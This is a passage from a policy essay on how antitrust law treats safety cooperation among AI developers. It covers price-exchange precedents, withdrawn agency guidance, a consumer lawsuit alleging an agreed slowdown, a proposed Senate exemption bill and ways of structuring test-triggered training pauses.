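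The judgment left lawyers unsure whether exchanging prices was always illegal. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said it was not, and that legality depended on the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

European courts took a similar approach to the British tractor exchange, which the European Commission had prohibited in 1992. They upheld the prohibition in 1994 and 1998. The Commission only had to show that, in such a concentrated market, the exchange reduced each seller's uncertainty about what the others were doing and so was likely to weaken competition. It did not have to prove that tractor prices had risen.

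The tractor data came from forms that British law required for registering new tractors for road use. The companies broke the law by arranging for the details to be sorted by seller and circulated among themselves.

A company that files only what a statute demands has not made an agreement with its rivals. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent ceilings amounted to price-fixing. The Supreme Court held that a restraint imposed by a government does not become an agreement just because everyone has to obey it. The same reasoning should protect an AI developer that publishes the safety report California requires.

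It would not protect everything in the report. If two developers privately agreed to include their training schedules, they would be carrying out an agreement through a public document. A developer that included its schedule without such an agreement would be acting alone, but that would be harder to argue if a rival responded with a matching schedule.

### When filings replace phone calls

Tougher enforcement against private contact may encourage firms to disclose more in public documents. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020) examined this in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, using leniency laws, which make cartels riskier to join by letting the first member to confess escape punishment. Many countries adopted these laws at different times. The researchers compared American firms by how exposed their industries were, through trade, to each new foreign law.

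Firms in the more exposed industries began to give more detail about their customers, contracts and products in their financial disclosures. They also blacked out less of the contracts they filed with the securities regulator. Firms normally withhold such details to protect themselves from competitors. A competitor could use them to see which customers a firm was serving and on what terms, without contacting it.

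The study measures what firms published, not the private conversations that publication may have replaced. A firm whose profits had depended on a cartel might also have had more to explain to investors once the cartel became riskier. But investors wanted information before the leniency laws too, and the timing suggests that public documents can partly substitute for private contact. If so, a strict ban on safety talks might lead AI developers to communicate more through essays, safety policies and model reports, which customers and officials could at least read too.

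### The guidance the agencies withdrew

American antitrust agencies used to describe some information exchanges that they would not normally challenge. Their health-care guidance from the 1990s covered price and wage surveys run by a third party, if the data were more than three months old and each figure drew on at least five providers, none contributing more than a quarter of the total. The Department of Justice withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so that July.

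In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Felstead (2026) reports in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

Restoring the old guidelines would give the leading AI developers only limited help. The guidelines had a "safety zone" for collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of the market, and another for research projects that faced at least three independent competitors. A project shared by most of the leading developers would probably have fallen outside both. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would assess a collaboration outside the zones, and companies no longer have that explanation.

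By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. In the meantime, companies can describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. According to ProMarket, this process could help keep a coalition of companies defending against AI-enabled attacks from becoming a front for a cartel. But a favourable letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

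### The consumers' suit

The four plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. On 18 September 2026, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages for themselves and other subscribers nationwide.

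According to Stan, the complaint alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and it contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded in agreement on the same day. The complaint traces the coordination to a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

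The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking for regulation. American courts generally protect joint requests to the government, even for rules that would limit competition, so the July statement is weak evidence of an illegal agreement.

*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because it shows that rivals can accept a plan without meeting. Amodei argued that developers needed to slow down together, and each chief executive could see what the others had said. But the film distributors changed their contracts after receiving the letter, whereas a chief executive who says that slowing down is a good idea has not necessarily promised to do anything. A court will want to know what each company promised to delay and for how long.

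Both sides can use Amodei's request for a waiver. In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat it as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating and knew this was legally risky. The companies can reply that nobody asks for permission to begin discussing an agreement that already exists. OpenAI's later statement that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks is better evidence of contact. It does not show that the companies discussed pace, but if the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about the discussions.

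Harm may be even harder to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show how good the products would have been without the alleged agreement. The only specific training delay in this account is Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks, which it announced more than two months after the suit and presented as its own decision. If the plaintiffs could prove that a joint delay made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less for two months, each subscriber would have lost $2, or $6 after tripling, too little to justify suing alone. Ten million subscribers could together claim $60 million, but they would first have to persuade the court to certify them as a class, partly by showing that they could prove the harm with common evidence.

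In early October, the case was still at the complaint stage and no class had been certified (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Based on the public statements alone, the allegation that the companies agreed to slow down looks weak, though internal records could change that.

### The waiver and the bill

Amodei wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between developers, or at least by permitting them. He wrote that officials would not need to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed consistent federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start working on safety.

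The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Under existing law, two companies can probably test each other's models or warn each other about an attack. An agreement on when to train the next model is legally much riskier. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

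Congress already had a bill that would cover both kinds of activity. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with colleagues in the House. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against foreign companies that send American models millions of queries and train their own models on the answers. The list of endorsers includes Google but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

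The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself, as well as foreign copying. It would exempt two activities from antitrust law.

| | Sharing information about a risk | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Required purpose | Only to deal with a listed security risk | Only to reduce a listed security risk |
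| Notice to the government | None | Written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division beforehand, naming the specific risk and the scope of the limit |
| Express ban on using the exemption for price-fixing or dividing markets | Yes | No |

The word "only" allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve another purpose. The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. If three developers delayed training partly to save a large amount on computing, they could lose the protection. Most price-fixing disguised as a delay would also fail this test, even though the bill's list of forbidden conduct applies only to sharing information.

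The bill requires notice but not approval, so companies could begin a delay as soon as they had filed. It sets no maximum length for a delay. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn of a joint delay, and researchers could not check whether the named risk justified it. Publishing the notice after a few months, with dangerous details removed, would reduce this problem.

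Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy legislation. Representative Bob Latta proposed similar wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. His version protected exchanges of information about strategies for delay, while the Senate bill explicitly protects agreements to delay. The Senate bill is with the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026).

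### Does the law deter safety work?

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that uncertainty can do harm even if most safety work is legal. A company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state officials who need not follow federal policy. The company bears those costs, while much of the benefit of cooperation goes to the public. It may therefore refuse to share a warning or test a rival's unreleased model even when it would probably win in court.

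As a possible example, he cites OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to limit their 2025 cross-tests to released models. Fear of regulators might explain that choice, but so might a wish to keep new models secret. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help it decide whether and how to collaborate on safety standards. OpenAI, however, says it worked with two rivals in 2026 without waiting for an exemption. There is little direct evidence that companies have abandoned safety work because of antitrust law, though they would rarely announce it. The Buist suit makes the fear more reasonable, since it was brought within a week and based on public statements alone.

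Felstead suggests new guidance or changes to two existing laws, rather than a general exemption from competition law. One of the laws covers joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. The other already exempts companies that share information about cyberattacks.

Opponents think the companies are asking for more than permission to share warnings. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. An exemption for joint delays could let the largest developers save money on training, protect products they have already built and agree on standards that smaller firms cannot afford to meet. The developers could describe each of these as a safety measure, and outsiders would lack the technical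 information to judge whether it was one. The companies can already ask Congress for rules that would bind all of them, including any that refused to join a private agreement.

Officials have been similarly suspicious. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. The administration has called the request "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. According to that article, the companies are seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei asked for a narrow one in his essay.

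In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes the experts without naming them or giving exact numbers. One said that industries had a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another worried that a congressional exemption would go out of date as the technology changed, and thought guidance would be easier to correct. A third wanted regulation in advance, saying developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep the public safe.

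Guidance would probably be enough to let firms run joint tests and warn each other about attacks, which need not delay any firm's products. It could not protect firms from private lawsuits over a joint pause.

### Why a pause that works looks like an agreement

Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pauses triggered by safety tests. If a model shows a dangerous ability, its developer stops work on it and the other developers hear about the result. They also pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. There are several ways to organise this, including a binding statute.

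| Form of pause | Who decides when it starts | What keeps a developer from carrying on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer separately | Public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | The auditor's checks and the contracts | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still stops the others |
| Formal agreement | The developers, under common rules | Checks and agreed penalties | High |
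| Statute | The legislature or a regulator | Legal penalties | Very low |

Suppose three developers agree to stop training above a certain level of ability. One of them could gain an advantage worth $200 million a month by secretly continuing. If inspectors visit every three months and always detect cheating, a developer could gain up to $600 million before being caught, so the penalty has to be larger than that. The developers need to define the level of ability precisely, let the inspectors in and commit to the penalty in advance.

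A plaintiff would have to prove that the companies made an agreement and what it required of them. The contract would supply most of that proof. The trigger would show what they had agreed to stop, the inspection reports would show that they were carrying out the plan, and the penalty would show that none was free to withdraw. Leaving these terms out would make the arrangement look more like independent decisions, but would also make cheating easier.

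The companies could argue that a court should weigh the pause under the rule of reason because its purpose was to prevent a disaster, but they might lose even under that standard. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheaper engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a disaster could harm people who had never bought their products. The companies would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

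A statute could require every developer to stop at the same level of ability, enforced by government inspectors and fines. The trigger, checks and penalties could be the same as those in the contract, but they would not be evidence of a conspiracy, because each company would be obeying the law. A developer could also expect its rivals to stop even if it had not negotiated with them. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

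In September, senators were discussing a less specific duty. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers could follow such a rule without coordinating, but it might not specify when they should pause. If they met privately to agree on which steps were "reasonable", they could face the same antitrust problem.

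If a state passed the law, the state would also have to make the important decisions itself. California once required wine producers to file prices with the state and barred merchants from selling to retailers at any other price. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1980 because the state enforced prices that it neither set nor reviewed. A state law that made every developer observe a pause designed by the largest companies could fail for the same reason.
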